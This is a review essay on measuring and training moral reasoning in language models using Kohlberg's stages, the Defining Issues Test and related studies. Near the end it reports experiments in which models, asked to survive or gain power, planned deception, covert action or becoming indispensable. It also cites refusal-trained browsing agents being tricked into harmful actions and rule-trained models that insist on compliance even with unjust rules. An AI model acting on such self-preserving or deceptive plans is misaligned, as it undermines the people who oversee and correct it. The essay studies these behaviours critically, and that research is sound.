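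Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned the values of the societies where each language is spoken. They cite a map based on the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. Russia is far from the English-speaking countries on this map, and Spain is close to them. But Russia and China are also close together, and all three models gave significantly different verdicts in Russian and Chinese. The researchers try to explain this difference with a diagonal line that separates the two countries on the map. ChatGPT's results don't fit the theory either, since its Russian and English verdicts were quite similar.

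Cultural values might still have influenced the verdicts, but a map of national averages can't show this if the researchers chose the dividing line after seeing the results. Asking Russian speakers about the same dilemmas would be a better test. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) took this approach with other dilemmas, collecting judgments from people in six languages, including Russian and Hindi. If a model's Russian verdicts resembled those of Russian speakers more than its English verdicts did, that would be evidence that it had absorbed their values, but not that either set of verdicts was more mature.

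### Rajesh and his neighbours

Rajesh, a teacher who eats meat, wants to live near his school, where all the families are strict vegetarians for religious reasons. One landlord will let him eat meat indoors as long as he never tells anyone, because the neighbours would object.

The chance score of 33.3 means four of the twelve considerations count as postconventional, but Tanmay and colleagues didn't publish which. Three of the most likely four are about conflicts between an individual and a group: whether society may dictate what a person eats, whether a private contract can justify breaking a local convention, and whether religious practices should come before an individual's needs. The fourth is whether hiding a fact is acceptable if it directly hurts nobody.

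Another item is whether Rajesh can persuade the landlord to consult the neighbours before making the contract. It looks like Stage 4 because it concerns keeping order in the neighbourhood. It could also fit Stage 6, where, according to Snarey and Samuelson, people also care about how a society reaches its agreements, and asking everyone affected is a good way to reach one. The item about the contract might belong at Stage 5 because it concerns a free agreement, or at Stage 4 because it is about what the law allows. The neighbours could add that they have a shared agreement of their own, which Rajesh and the landlord plan to break without telling them.

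Suppose that one respondent cares most about Rajesh's freedom and another about his neighbours:

| Rank | Cares about Rajesh's freedom | Cares about the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| First | May society dictate what he eats? | Can the landlord consult the neighbours? |
| Second | Does a private contract justify breaking a convention? | Is there a local law against eating meat? |
| Third | Should religion come before an individual's needs? | Does the neighbours' religion really forbid meat? |
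| Fourth | Is it acceptable to hide a fact that directly hurts nobody? | Is it acceptable to hide a fact that directly hurts nobody? |
| **P-score with the contract at Stage 5 and consultation at Stage 4** | 100 | 10 |
| **P-score with the contract at Stage 4 and consultation at Stage 5** | 70 | 50 |

Swapping the stages of two items reduces the gap from 90 points to 20, although neither respondent has changed an answer and the chance score is still 33.3. Whoever assigns the stages must decide whether a private agreement or a conversation with the neighbours is the more principled way to settle the matter, and that is much of what the two respondents disagree about. The four researchers agreed on every item's stage, but people who share an outlook could agree on a coding that favours it. Conservatives have a similar complaint about the original DIT.

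Many Indians would disagree with the second respondent and defend Rajesh's freedom, because vegetarian-only housing often keeps out Muslims and lower-caste Hindus.

Monojit Choudhury, who worked on both studies, hopes to avoid building one set of values into a model. In *Machines and morality* (2024), an article from his university, MBZUAI, he says models should be capable of the highest form of ethical reasoning with whatever values a user supplies. This would require a measure of reasoning that doesn't favour particular values, and Rajesh's dilemma shows how hard it is to write one.

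Tanmay and colleagues treat GPT-4's low score on this story as poor performance, but they don't report which considerations it ranked highest. GPT-4 may have given too little weight to Rajesh's rights, or its rankings may have favoured asking the neighbours.

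## Whether a stage score is a valid measurement of a language model

Psychologists interpret a person's P-score using evidence from outside the test. Scores tend to rise with education, correlate with understanding of moral arguments, and have some connection with behaviour. This evidence comes from people, so it doesn't automatically apply to a language model with the same score.

A stage score could be a valid measurement of a language model if the model resembled people in the relevant ways. The answers would have to come from something like a single respondent, whose views don't change when someone relabels the options. A high score would have to go with noticing moral problems and acting well. If the score is supposed to represent a stage of development, the model must also have gone through the earlier stages first. Researchers have studied several of these points, though usually with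 tests other than Kohlberg's.

### Who is answering?

The students in Emler's study could raise their P-scores by answering as a radical would, but they also had answers of their own. A language model can write in almost anyone's voice, so it's less clear which answers are its own.

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Simmons (2022) told models to answer with a particular political identity, such as liberal. The models' vocabulary shifted towards the moral concerns associated with that identity, and the effect seemed stronger in larger models. If larger models are better at imitation, a high stage score from one of them is weaker evidence of a settled outlook.

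One reply is that a chatbot does have a default character. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar, a philosopher whose lab tests the moral abilities of language models, describes a model trained only to predict text as a kind of superposition of billions of possible personas. Later training makes one of them dominant. On this view, a stage score belongs to the persona users normally meet, much as a person's score belongs to that person and not to everyone they could imitate. This is a reasonable way to identify the respondent if the persona gives much the same answers when nothing important has changed.

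Language models' answers to moral questions often change with the wording or format, so a stage score may partly reflect how the test was written. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that models' choices changed when the researchers renamed "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". MINT Lab cites a study by Yuan and colleagues (2024) of 20 models and 1,730 dilemmas in which both options are defensible. Even the best models gave the same answer only 60 to 80 percent of the time when the researchers reworded a dilemma. Some models have also given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a brief reply. This is a problem for Kohlberg's tradition, which includes both an interview and a questionnaire, because a model's score could depend on which one is used.

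These studies mostly measured verdicts, and a model could give a different verdict on the Heinz dilemma and still rank the same considerations highest. But the 15-point difference between ChatGPT 4o's two DIT-2 results suggests that P-scores can shift too.

### Whether human tests keep their structure

Psychologists trust a questionnaire partly because people answer related items consistently. People who agree with one item about fairness tend to agree with the others, and their answers predict what they say about actual cases of cheating. Nunes and colleagues tested whether this holds for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, two models from 2023.

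The researchers used two tests based on Haidt's theory of moral foundations. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, respondents rate how relevant general considerations are to moral judgments, such as whether someone acted unfairly. In the Moral Foundations Vignettes, they rate how wrong the behavior is in 68 short scenes, such as an athlete taking a shortcut to win a marathon. The researchers ran both tests on each model 200 times, changing which test came first, and treated every valid run as one participant.

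To see how well the items fit together, they calculated Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when items on the same theme rise and fall together:

| | Questionnaire | Vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

The models were about as consistent as people within each test, although Claude answered the questionnaire inconsistently. But the connection between the two tests was much weaker in the models than in people. In people, questionnaire answers explain 17 to 38 percent of the variation in judgments about the vignettes, depending on the theme. In the models, they never explained more than about 10 percent. Nunes and colleagues called this hypocrisy because the models' judgments of particular cases didn't reflect the values they expressed.

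The statistics don't quite support that charge. People's answers to the two tests are related because people have different values, but 200 runs of one model differ mainly by chance. If a model gave fairness the highest rating and called cheating extremely wrong on every run, its values and judgments would match perfectly, but the analysis would find no relationship because neither answer varied. A lack of real variation between runs could also explain Claude's low alpha on the questionnaire.

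A better version of this study would treat each model as one respondent and test many models. The same design could show whether models' answers to the DIT cluster into its three schemas. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so fifty models wouldn't be as independent as fifty people.

Existing results hint that human patterns may not carry over to language models. *AI Psychometrics* reports that models put more weight on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans do, a pattern usually found in conservatives. People with high P-scores tend to be liberal, so a chatbot with both a high P-score and this pattern would be unusual by human standards. But the studies didn't all use the same models, and some models may simply have rated every moral concern as important.

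### Noticing what matters

The DIT gives respondents twelve considerations to choose from, so they don't have to work out what is morally important about a situation. Rest's theory treats that as a separate ability from moral judgment, and he never claimed that the DIT measured it. It is fairly safe to leave this ability untested in people, since most adults will notice that a man bleeding in the street needs help, but researchers can't assume that a language model has it.

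Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. Nearly all of the papers gave the models prepared cases containing little except the facts that mattered. Snoswell et al. think that preparing a case this way does 99 percent of the work for the model.

Two experiments tested how much difference it makes. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked six models and a group of ordinary people to analyse twelve published moral scenarios. Each respondent listed the morally relevant features, weighed them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without being told which came from models. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five tasks, and most did better on at least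 one.

The second experiment used twelve unpublished scenarios that included irrelevant details and had been rewritten to remove morally loaded words. This time three of the six models did significantly worse than people at picking out the relevant features. The percentages below, calculated from the published coefficients, show how often each model's answer would be expected to beat a human's on that task.

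| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, but the changes are modest for every model except Claude. The human competition was also stronger than the phrase "ordinary people" suggests, because the researchers used the best of several human answers to each scenario but only the first answer from each model. The new scenarios also differed from the old ones in several ways at once. The models may have struggled with the irrelevant details or the lack of moral vocabulary, or they may have done well on the published scenarios because they had seen them before.

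Professional philosophers did no better than the ordinary respondents in the second experiment. Philosophical training may not help people notice what matters in everyday situations, or the judges, who weren't philosophers, may have been unable to recognise the better answers.

The same laboratory has since published a more encouraging result. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer models 1,000 short cases, first on their own and then with irrelevant details added, after an emotional story, or in the middle of an unrelated conversation. The researchers used software to compare the meaning of the features each model listed with and without these distractions. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed much the same.

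This method avoids having one language model grade another, which the researchers compare to students marking each other's homework. But it measures only whether a model's list stays the same, and the researchers rely on earlier studies of clean cases for whether the list was right. They also selected the cases that scored highest on a dictionary of moral words, whereas the earlier experiment had removed such words. The relevant features may therefore have been easy to spot even among distractions. The newer result is good evidence that current models can ignore distractions, but it doesn't show how well they notice a moral problem that isn't described in moral language.

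### The same knowledge, asked for differently

How much moral understanding a model seems to have also depends on the form of the question. The benchmark introduced by Chiu (2026), in *MoReBench*, scores models' written analyses of moral dilemmas against checklists that philosophers wrote for each case. Leading models missed a good deal of what was on the lists. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this comparison is unfair, because the philosophers' task was to list everything a good analysis might include and the models' task was to write an answer. When they asked models to write checklists too, the models covered most of the philosophers' points:

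| Model | Score for its written analysis | Share of the philosophers' points in its checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |

The models can list more considerations than they mention in an ordinary answer. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did better on the checklist task than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that listing considerations is easy for almost any model. The written analyses distinguish between the models much better, presumably because a model has to select and organise the considerations.

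Rest's group valued the DIT because it gives people credit for what they understand but can't explain. A language model, by contrast, can easily list respectable considerations but has difficulty using them. A test that supplies the considerations is therefore likely to overstate its moral reasoning.

### From reasons to conduct

In people, moral judgment is modestly related to behaviour. For models, Lazar distinguishes the ability to understand moral reasons from the disposition to act on them, and says his own research has mostly tested understanding. He adds that either can exist without the other. Someone can know the right thing to do and not do it, or be reliably decent with no gift for moral argument.

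Snoswell and colleagues go further and write that a model's grasp of moral concepts doesn't predict whether its behaviour conforms to them. They cite a 2024 study by Kumar and colleagues, which found that models trained to refuse harmful requests were easy to trick into carrying them out when the models were operating a web browser. A model's good answers in conversation are therefore a poor guide to what it will do as an agent, a system that takes actions such as clicking buttons and sending messages.

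An example closer to Kohlberg's stages is Lazar's claim that models trained to follow rules also become "obsessively in favor of enforcing compliance" by the people they advise, even when the rules are absurd, unjust or illegitimate. A Stage 5 reasoner is supposed to ask whether a rule deserves to be obeyed. A chatbot could rank the wife's right to live above the druggist's property and then refuse to help a user get around an unjust rule, a refusal that looks more like Stage 4. The refusal alone doesn't establish the model's stage, because a thoughtful person might also refuse in case the user was lying about the rule. But if a model's refusals don't depend on whether the rule is just, they aren't guided by the principles it ranks highest on the DIT.

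Moral knowledge can affect what a system does if someone designs the system to use it. MINT Lab describes a 2021 experiment in which Hendrycks and colleagues used a model's moral judgments to steer game-playing agents. The agents behaved immorally 39 percent less often and did just as well at the games. But the judgments came from a separate part of the system, so the experiment doesn't show that a model with better judgment will behave better by itself.

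To validate stage scores, researchers would need to give many models both a stage test and a set of realistic tasks with opportunities to behave badly, then check whether the scores predict the behaviour. This would be difficult with the models tested so far. Kasat and colleagues tested 13 models, and in a sample that size a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, which is stronger than research on people suggests it would be. All 13 models also averaged between Stage 5 and Stage 6, so their scores differed too little to predict much.

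### Several moral theories in one answer

Kohlberg thought that a person at a given stage uses the same kind of reasoning on different problems. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, looked for consistency within a single answer. They had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B answer 1,200 moral questions, each in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five moral theories according to how much the step relied on each. The theories included Kant's ethics of duty, utilitarianism and Aristotle's ethics of virtue.

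The leading theory changed in 55 to 58 percent of the moves from one step to the next. Only 16 to 18 percent of the answers kept the same leading theory throughout.

This is less chaotic than it sounds, because the leading theory often didn't dominate a step. Its most common score was about 35 of the 100 points, with the rest split among the other four theories, so a modest shift in emphasis could change which one led. The third step's instructions also encouraged variety by telling the model to consider multiple perspectives. And the answers were more consistent than chance would predict. If the leader at each step were drawn at random from just three equally likely theories, only about 4 percent of answers would keep the same leader throughout.

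Using several theories may even be good reasoning. In a related experiment, Huang and colleagues made six OpenAI models stick to one theory, and accuracy on the benchmark questions fell from 60.8 to 53.4 percent. Human raters found answers that switched theories as coherent as those that didn't, although the researchers warn that their rating scale may have been too crude to detect a difference.

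A moral theory isn't a stage, so a model can switch between Kantian and utilitarian reasoning while staying within Rest's postconventional schema. An answer that began with everyone's rights and ended with what the speaker could get away with would be evidence against a single stage, but Huang and colleagues' categories weren't designed to detect that shift.

Switching theories did have one possible drawback. When researchers tried to talk the models out of their conclusions, the models gave way 88 percent of the time if their answers had switched theories, compared with 68 percent if their answers had been consistent. The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.015 implies, because the significance test treats the 120 attempts as independent even though they came from only 40 answers, each challenged in three ways.

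A bigger problem for stage scores is that a model's reasons can depend on when it gives them. MINT Lab reports that in trolley dilemmas, models appealed more to rules when they reasoned before choosing and more to consequences when they explained a choice afterwards. Both kinds of reason can be postconventional, so the stage might not change. But a scorer who reads only the explanation may be scoring reasons that had little to do with the choice. None of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed checked whether a model's verdicts rested on the justifications it gave.

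### Has anything developed?

For a language model, the closest equivalent of Kohlberg's twenty-year study would use checkpoints, the copies that developers save at intervals during training. Researchers could give each checkpoint the same dilemmas and see whether the model's reasons moved from Stage 2 to Stage 3 to Stage 4 without skipping a stage or going back. The DIT and written-answer studies of models all tested finished systems, so their scores are not evidence that models go through the stages in order.

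Comparing successive releases doesn't answer the question either. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) tested many models on dilemmas about driverless cars, including versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 released between March 2023 and April 2024. According to MINT Lab, updates didn't consistently bring the models' choices closer to people's and sometimes moved them further away. This is some evidence against steady moral progress across releases, but a new release may reflect a change of company policy as much as further learning, and closeness to public opinion doesn't indicate a Kohlberg stage.

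In a checkpoint study, a model tested early in training can't follow instructions, so it might choose questionnaire items by their position, as GPT-3 did, and get a score near chance that has nothing to do with its moral outlook. Researchers could avoid this by measuring which of two reasons the model assigns a higher probability as a continuation of the story. But if the model learned to predict "he will go to prison" earlier in training than "her right to live outranks his property", that might be only because the first sentence is simpler and more common. To rule this out, the researchers would have to match the reasons for length and for how often similar sentences appear in the training text.

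An ordered sequence would be surprising given how these models learn. The training text contains reasons from every stage, in whatever order the developers supply it, and a model that predicts the text well must be able to continue all of them. If Lazar is right that later training brings out one persona among many, a chatbot's preference for Stage 5 reasons might appear because training selected a way of talking that was already available. This would differ from a child's development, because a child at Stage 2 doesn't already have a Stage 5 persona to bring out.

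### Testing moral competence directly

Some researchers would rather drop the stages and test directly for what they want from a model. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., Nature, 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its answers are morally appropriate, and it is competent if it gives those answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Lind's Moral Competence Test uses "competence" in a different sense.

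In their roadmap, Haas and colleagues identify three difficulties. A model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training data instead of working anything out, which they call the facsimile problem. Moral questions also depend on many considerations at once, and what is acceptable varies between cultures.

For the facsimile problem, they recommend new questions that a model can't have seen, written so that the answer that sounds right is wrong. They would also change one detail of a case at a time to test whether a model responds to the right considerations. Joshua May, a co-author, gave examples to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, so a competent model should change its answer when the party is added. It should not change its answer based on whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday.

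Researchers could use the same method to improve a stage test, for example by changing the Heinz story so that the wife has refused the drug or the drug almost certainly won't work. A model that still ranked her right to live first would probably be repeating a familiar answer to a familiar story. The standard DIT can't detect this because its stories never change.

Snoswell and colleagues propose a standard of reasonableness, which doesn't require correct answers. People in a free society expect each other to be reasonable about morality without expecting agreement. A reasonable agent, in their sense, reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes only understandable mistakes. Snoswell and colleagues note that researchers assessing the quality of moral reasoning have tended to rely on moral foundations or Kohlberg's stages,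 and they want the field to try other approaches.

This standard has the advantage of not ranking one outlook above all others. Gilligan's Amy could meet it, and so could a conservative Baptist or Rajesh's vegetarian neighbours, though all of them might score low on a test derived from Kohlberg's interview. It also requires consistency, which a single DIT score doesn't measure.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes testing whether a model meets certain structural conditions for moral competence before anyone decides which values it should have. Others doubt that current models could have moral competence in the full sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, today's models lack it, however well they reason.

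These proposals don't escape the cultural objection, because someone still has to decide which verdicts are acceptable and which details are irrelevant. The day of the week may not affect whether a lie is wrong, but it matters a great deal to an observant Jew whose employer wants him to work on Saturday. In Shweder's case of the man who ate chicken, the date of the father's death decided the matter for the Indians but would have been irrelevant to the Americans. Haas and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that writing tests for different cultures may take an international effort. Their approach at least makes the disagreement visible, because the researchers have to say which details they think should matter, whereas in the DIT that decision is hidden in a scoring key.

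### A more modest use for stage scores

The best defence of stage scores is that they describe the reasons a model favours, even if they don't measure its moral development. A P-score of 60 means that a model gave 60 percent of its ranking points to postconventional considerations on the dilemmas and prompts tested. That is true whether or not the model understands those considerations, has a stable character or would act on them. Knowing which reasons a model favours is useful when it gives moral advice to millions of people.

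The test is also cheap to run. Tanmay and colleagues' full procedure takes 432 prompts per model, and Han and Chua used 150. Neither needs a panel of philosophers or hundreds of paid judges, and the scoring is simple arithmetic. A developer could repeat the test after every update and quickly see whether a chatbot had begun to appeal more to the law and less to people's rights.

A stage score used as a description should be reported without the human norms, because saying that a model reasons like a graduate student suggests that it has the understanding and experience that usually go with such a score. The description also has to be accurate, so researchers would still need to shuffle the items, vary the wording and include dilemmas that the model hasn't seen.

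The P-score may not be the best summary of a language model's answers. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares models' advice on real dilemmas with people's judgments and finds that models rely on a narrower set of values. Models agree with people when people mostly agree, but fail to reflect the range of opinion on contested cases. A model that ranked postconventional considerations as the four most important on every dilemma would get the highest possible P-score and would also be about as narrow as the test allows. An update that made a model more one-sided could therefore look like moral progress.

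Studies would be more useful if they published the scores for all three schemas and the considerations that the model ranked highest on each story. Readers could then see what GPT-4 chose on Rajesh's dilemma, where it scored badly, and judge whether its choices gave too little weight to his freedom or due weight to his neighbours.

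## Proposals to teach AI systems morality in stages

Some researchers want to use Kohlberg's theory to train AI systems as well as to test them. They hope that a system guided towards mature moral judgment, as a child is, would be more reliable than one that only learns which answers people approve of. Kohlberg and his colleagues spent years trying to speed up moral development in schools, so there is some evidence about what such teaching can do. Their methods were quite different from a course that covers the stages in order.

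### What worked in classrooms

In 1966 Elliot Turiel tested whether children learn best from reasoning slightly more advanced than their own. An adult gave boys of about twelve or thirteen arguments on both sides of a dilemma, using reasoning one stage below the boy's own, one stage above or two stages above. Arguments one stage above changed the boys' reasoning most, although the effect was small. The usual explanation is that a child can follow such an argument well enough to notice what his own reasoning leaves out, but cannot follow an argument two stages above his own.

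Teachers came to know this as the "+1" rule, but it may matter less than it seems. In a similar experiment in 1982, Lawrence Walker found that children who heard arguments two stages above their own also advanced, but only to the next stage. If that is right, children move through the stages in order even if the teacher doesn't present them in order.

Moshe Blatt's classroom discussions added disagreement. A class usually contains children at more than one stage, so they hear more advanced arguments from one another and have to answer objections. *Secondary School Moral Discussion Programmes Led by Social Studies Teachers* (Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues, 1977) tested whether ordinary teachers could lead such discussions. The study varied the number of discussions and the teachers' preparation. Students advanced substantially in some classrooms but not others, and the number of discussions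 was one of three factors associated with change.

Kohlberg also thought that schools teach values through the way adults run them. He tells of his son's second-grade teacher, who unintentionally taught a moral lesson by yelling at boys for not putting their books back. His son thought of them as the "bad boys" and didn't want to be one of them.

Cluster School, which opened in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1974 with Kohlberg's help, tried to do this kind of teaching deliberately. Each student and teacher had one vote on rules and discipline. The idea was that people take other points of view more seriously when they have to live together under the rules they make.

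In these methods, the teacher starts from the way students already reason and gives them cause to be dissatisfied with it, rather than teaching the stages one after another.

### Goertzel and Bugaj's four stages

Ben Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj made an early and unusually detailed proposal for machines. They presented *Stages of Ethical Development in Artificial General Intelligence Systems* at a workshop of AGI-08, a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as people can. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, reprint the stages:

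| Stage | Kind of thinking | What the system is like |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ethical | Infantile to early concrete | It shows empathy erratically and doesn't consistently consider anyone's rights, intentions or feelings. |
| Conventional | Concrete | It appreciates the Golden Rule, has an intuitive idea of fairness and can model other minds to some extent. It empathises mainly with those like itself. |
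| Mature | Formal | It works its principles into a coherent system, uses reason to extend empathy to unfamiliar people and judges when to act on empathy. |
| Enlightened | Reflexive | It gives up moral certainty, recognises its own biases and will revise its deepest beliefs. It has compassion for all sentient beings. |

All the kinds of thinking except the last come from Piaget. Concrete thinking deals with particular things and formal thinking with abstractions. Goertzel and Bugaj added the last, a reflexive stage in which a system can examine and change its own ways of reasoning. They also drew on William Perry, who studied how college students stop expecting every question to have one right answer.

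One proposal draws on Kohlberg for reasoning about justice and on Gilligan for reasoning about relationships. A system has to integrate the two to reach the mature stage, so one that reasoned well about rights but had no empathy would remain at the conventional stage. Kohlberg's Stages 5 and 6 both fall within the mature stage, where the pragmatism of a social contract conflicts with the idealism of universal principles. The enlightened stage goes beyond Kohlberg's stages. A system that reaches it also knows that it will sometimes slip back to an earlier stage and watches for this, whereas Kohlberg thought people don't go back.

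Goertzel and Pitt changed the requirement for maturity to integrating six kinds of memory. A mature system should be able to compare a case with earlier ones, mirror another person's feelings, reason from stated principles and do the right thing from habit. It also needs to notice when a situation calls for moral thought, and to manage its own goals ethically.

OpenCog's developers planned to teach it in a game world where human players would act as teachers. OpenCog would start with a bias towards seeking the teacher's approval. The players would reward or reproach its choices and explain why, and it would also watch how they treated one another. Bugaj and Goertzel had already argued in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction* that a system should see examples of its principles in its own experience.

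Goertzel and Pitt proposed teaching abstract justice later, because they thought such lessons would be little use to a system that hadn't yet learned to share with its peers and so had no experience to connect them to. This is a good argument for teaching in order when a system learns mainly by acting in a world. But the stage tables contain no test for deciding when a system has passed a stage, and the teaching scheme was a plan without experimental results.

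### Newer proposals and their rivals

*Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper, makes a similar proposal for future AGI agents. It recommends training them in stages of increasing perceptual, cognitive and behavioural complexity, and teaching values at a level suited to each stage instead of adding them at the end. It compares this to raising children, since a child who learns to avoid tantrums is likely to become a more responsible adult. It concedes that values learned this way may still fail under stress, as they do in people.

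*Bounded Morality* (2026) focuses on capacity more than the order of stages. People have limited time and memory, so they can consider only some of the individuals, groups and future consequences that a decision affects. A system that copies human judgments may copy these limits too. The paper therefore recommends designing systems whose moral reasoning expands as their capacity grows. This expansion resembles development, but it doesn't require passing through Kohlberg's stages.

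Most moral training has no stages. According to *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025), researchers generally fine-tune a model (train it further) on descriptions of moral situations paired with judgments or actions. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to make a model consistent with a chosen moral theory, such as utilitarianism, without teaching it an earlier theory first. They rewarded both the decision that the theory supports and reasoning that fits the theory, and the training carried over to unfamiliar scenarios.

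*Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment* (Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes leaving the choice of values out of training as far as possible. A developer or user would give the model an ethical policy along with the question, and the model would work out what the policy implies. This approach requires a model that reasons well, but it doesn't assume the model learned to do so in any particular way.

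### Training straight to Stage 6

The experiments that come closest to staged moral training are by Taichiro Endo of Tokyo Gakugei University, though they leave out the stages in between. Endo (2025), in *Developmental Support Approach to AI's Autonomous Growth*, describes a pilot with OpenAI's GPT-4o, based on the idea that people mature by having experiences and reflecting on them:

1. A language model writes a moral dilemma.
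2. The model in training describes what it would do and why.
3. It reads an explanation of Kohlberg's six stages and estimates the stage of its own answer.
4. It rewrites the answer as if it had reached a higher stage.

Endo then trained the model using supervised fine-tuning, which taught it to reproduce the rewritten answers, and direct preference optimisation, which taught it to favour each rewritten answer over the original. *Beyond Control: Nurturing a Benevolent Superintelligence* (2025), a longer account of the pilot, reports that it used 50 dilemmas for training and 20 for testing.

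A language model rated the trained model's answers at Stage 6, and developmental psychologists checked the rating. Endo also told both versions of GPT-4o to protect themselves by any means, including deception. The original proposed controlling information and acting covertly, while the trained one proposed cooperation and shared values. But the tone improved more than the plan, since in the longer account both answers include the aim of getting people to see the model as beneficial and indispensable.

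Endo's *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment* (2026), a larger study, trained GPT-4o and two models each from the Llama3 and Qwen3 families on 50 dilemmas with Stage 6 answers. Two reviewers trained in Kohlberg's scoring method rated answers to 20 new dilemmas and agreed well (kappa = 0.85). Trained reviewers are rare in this research, which usually relies on model judges or untrained raters. However, these reviewers gave Stage 6 scores, which Kohlberg's final manual doesn't include.

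Endo also gave the models 40 prompts that allowed them to deceive people to survive or gain power. Reviewers classed an answer as deceptive if the model complied by planning deception or manipulation, and as non-deceptive if it refused the request or reframed it ethically.

| Model | Average stage, before and after | Deceptive answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in Japanese | 4.7 → 6.0 | 62.5% → 12.5% |
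| GPT-4o, in English | 4.9 → 6.0 | 45% → 22.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 5.1 → 5.6 | 87.5% after training |
| Llama3-3B | 5.0 → 5.8 | 75% after training |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.8 → 5.7 | 22.5% → 37.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.5 → 5.8 | 40% → 50% |

Endo concludes that GPT-4o internalised the principles, that Llama3 learned only the ethical language and that Qwen3 learned to use that language to justify deception. The results support only part of this. The drop in deception for GPT-4o in Japanese is much too large to be chance. The drop in English is less certain, with a p-value of about 0.06 on the test Endo used for the Japanese result. Neither increase for Qwen3 is statistically significant, so the training may have had no effect on how often those models deceived.

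Endo's case against Qwen3 therefore depends on reading its answers. When asked for a plan to maximise its power, the trained Qwen3-32B proposed building influence on universal ethical principles and promoting ethical AI. That answer is worrying, but it is similar to the trained GPT-4o's plan to become indispensable through cooperation, which Endo presented as a success. Endo acknowledges he didn't measure how well the reviewers agreed about which answers were deceptive.

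Endo also trained the models in different ways. He used OpenAI's service for GPT-4o and infers that it adjusts all the model's parameters. For the others, he trained a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged. He thinks this is the main reason the results differed, and says a controlled study would have to train every model the same way.

Even for GPT-4o, it isn't clear that Stage 6 contributed to the improvement. Endo didn't train a comparison model on the same 50 dilemmas with sensible answers written without reference to Kohlberg. Such answers might have reduced deception just as much.

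The models started at about Stage 5, so the Stage 6 answers happened to be roughly one stage above their own, as the +1 rule recommends. This is the only resemblance to Turiel's experiment. GPT-4o wrote the Stage 6 answers before the training began, so it could already produce them on request, which a child at a lower stage could not do. The training changed which answers it gave by default.

### What could the order add?

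Language models pick up moral norms from their training text, a process that *Against Coercion* (2026) calls "pattern absorption". That text contains reasons from every one of Kohlberg's stages, so a model has already seen reasons from the final stage before a moral curriculum begins.

The order of training examples can still matter in machine learning. In curriculum learning, developers arrange them from easy to hard. *Problem-Solving Logic Guided Curriculum In-Context Learning for LLMs Complex Reasoning* (2025) describes this as an effective way to improve training and lists studies that applied it to language models, including one that arranged material by school stage and one on medical questions. But in *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2021) found little benefit on standard image-recognition tests, except when training time was short or the data contained many errors.

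*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) tested a curriculum on a task with some moral content, classifying character profiles from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. The model first learned to tell opposites apart, such as lawful good and chaotic evil, then finer distinctions, and finally sorted characters into 36 profiles by alignment and motivation. It did no better than a model trained directly on the full task. This is only weak evidence about moral training, because recognising a character's morals is very different from having morals.

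Even if curricula generally worked, there is also reason to doubt that Kohlberg's stages would make a good one. A pupil who moves on to algebra still needs arithmetic, which remains correct, but a model that had learned at Stage 1 to care only about punishment would have to stop caring only about that. *Bounded Alignment* relies on early values lasting as a system becomes more capable. If they do last, starting with fear and self-interest would be reckless, and if they don't, the choice of starting values hardly matters.

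A defender could reply that the model should learn to understand the lower stages without adopting them. Training could show it a Stage 2 argument, a case where that argument fails, and a better argument that handles the case. This would be closer to what Kohlberg's teachers did, and it might help. But the benefit would come from the comparison within each example, so shuffling the examples would not remove it.

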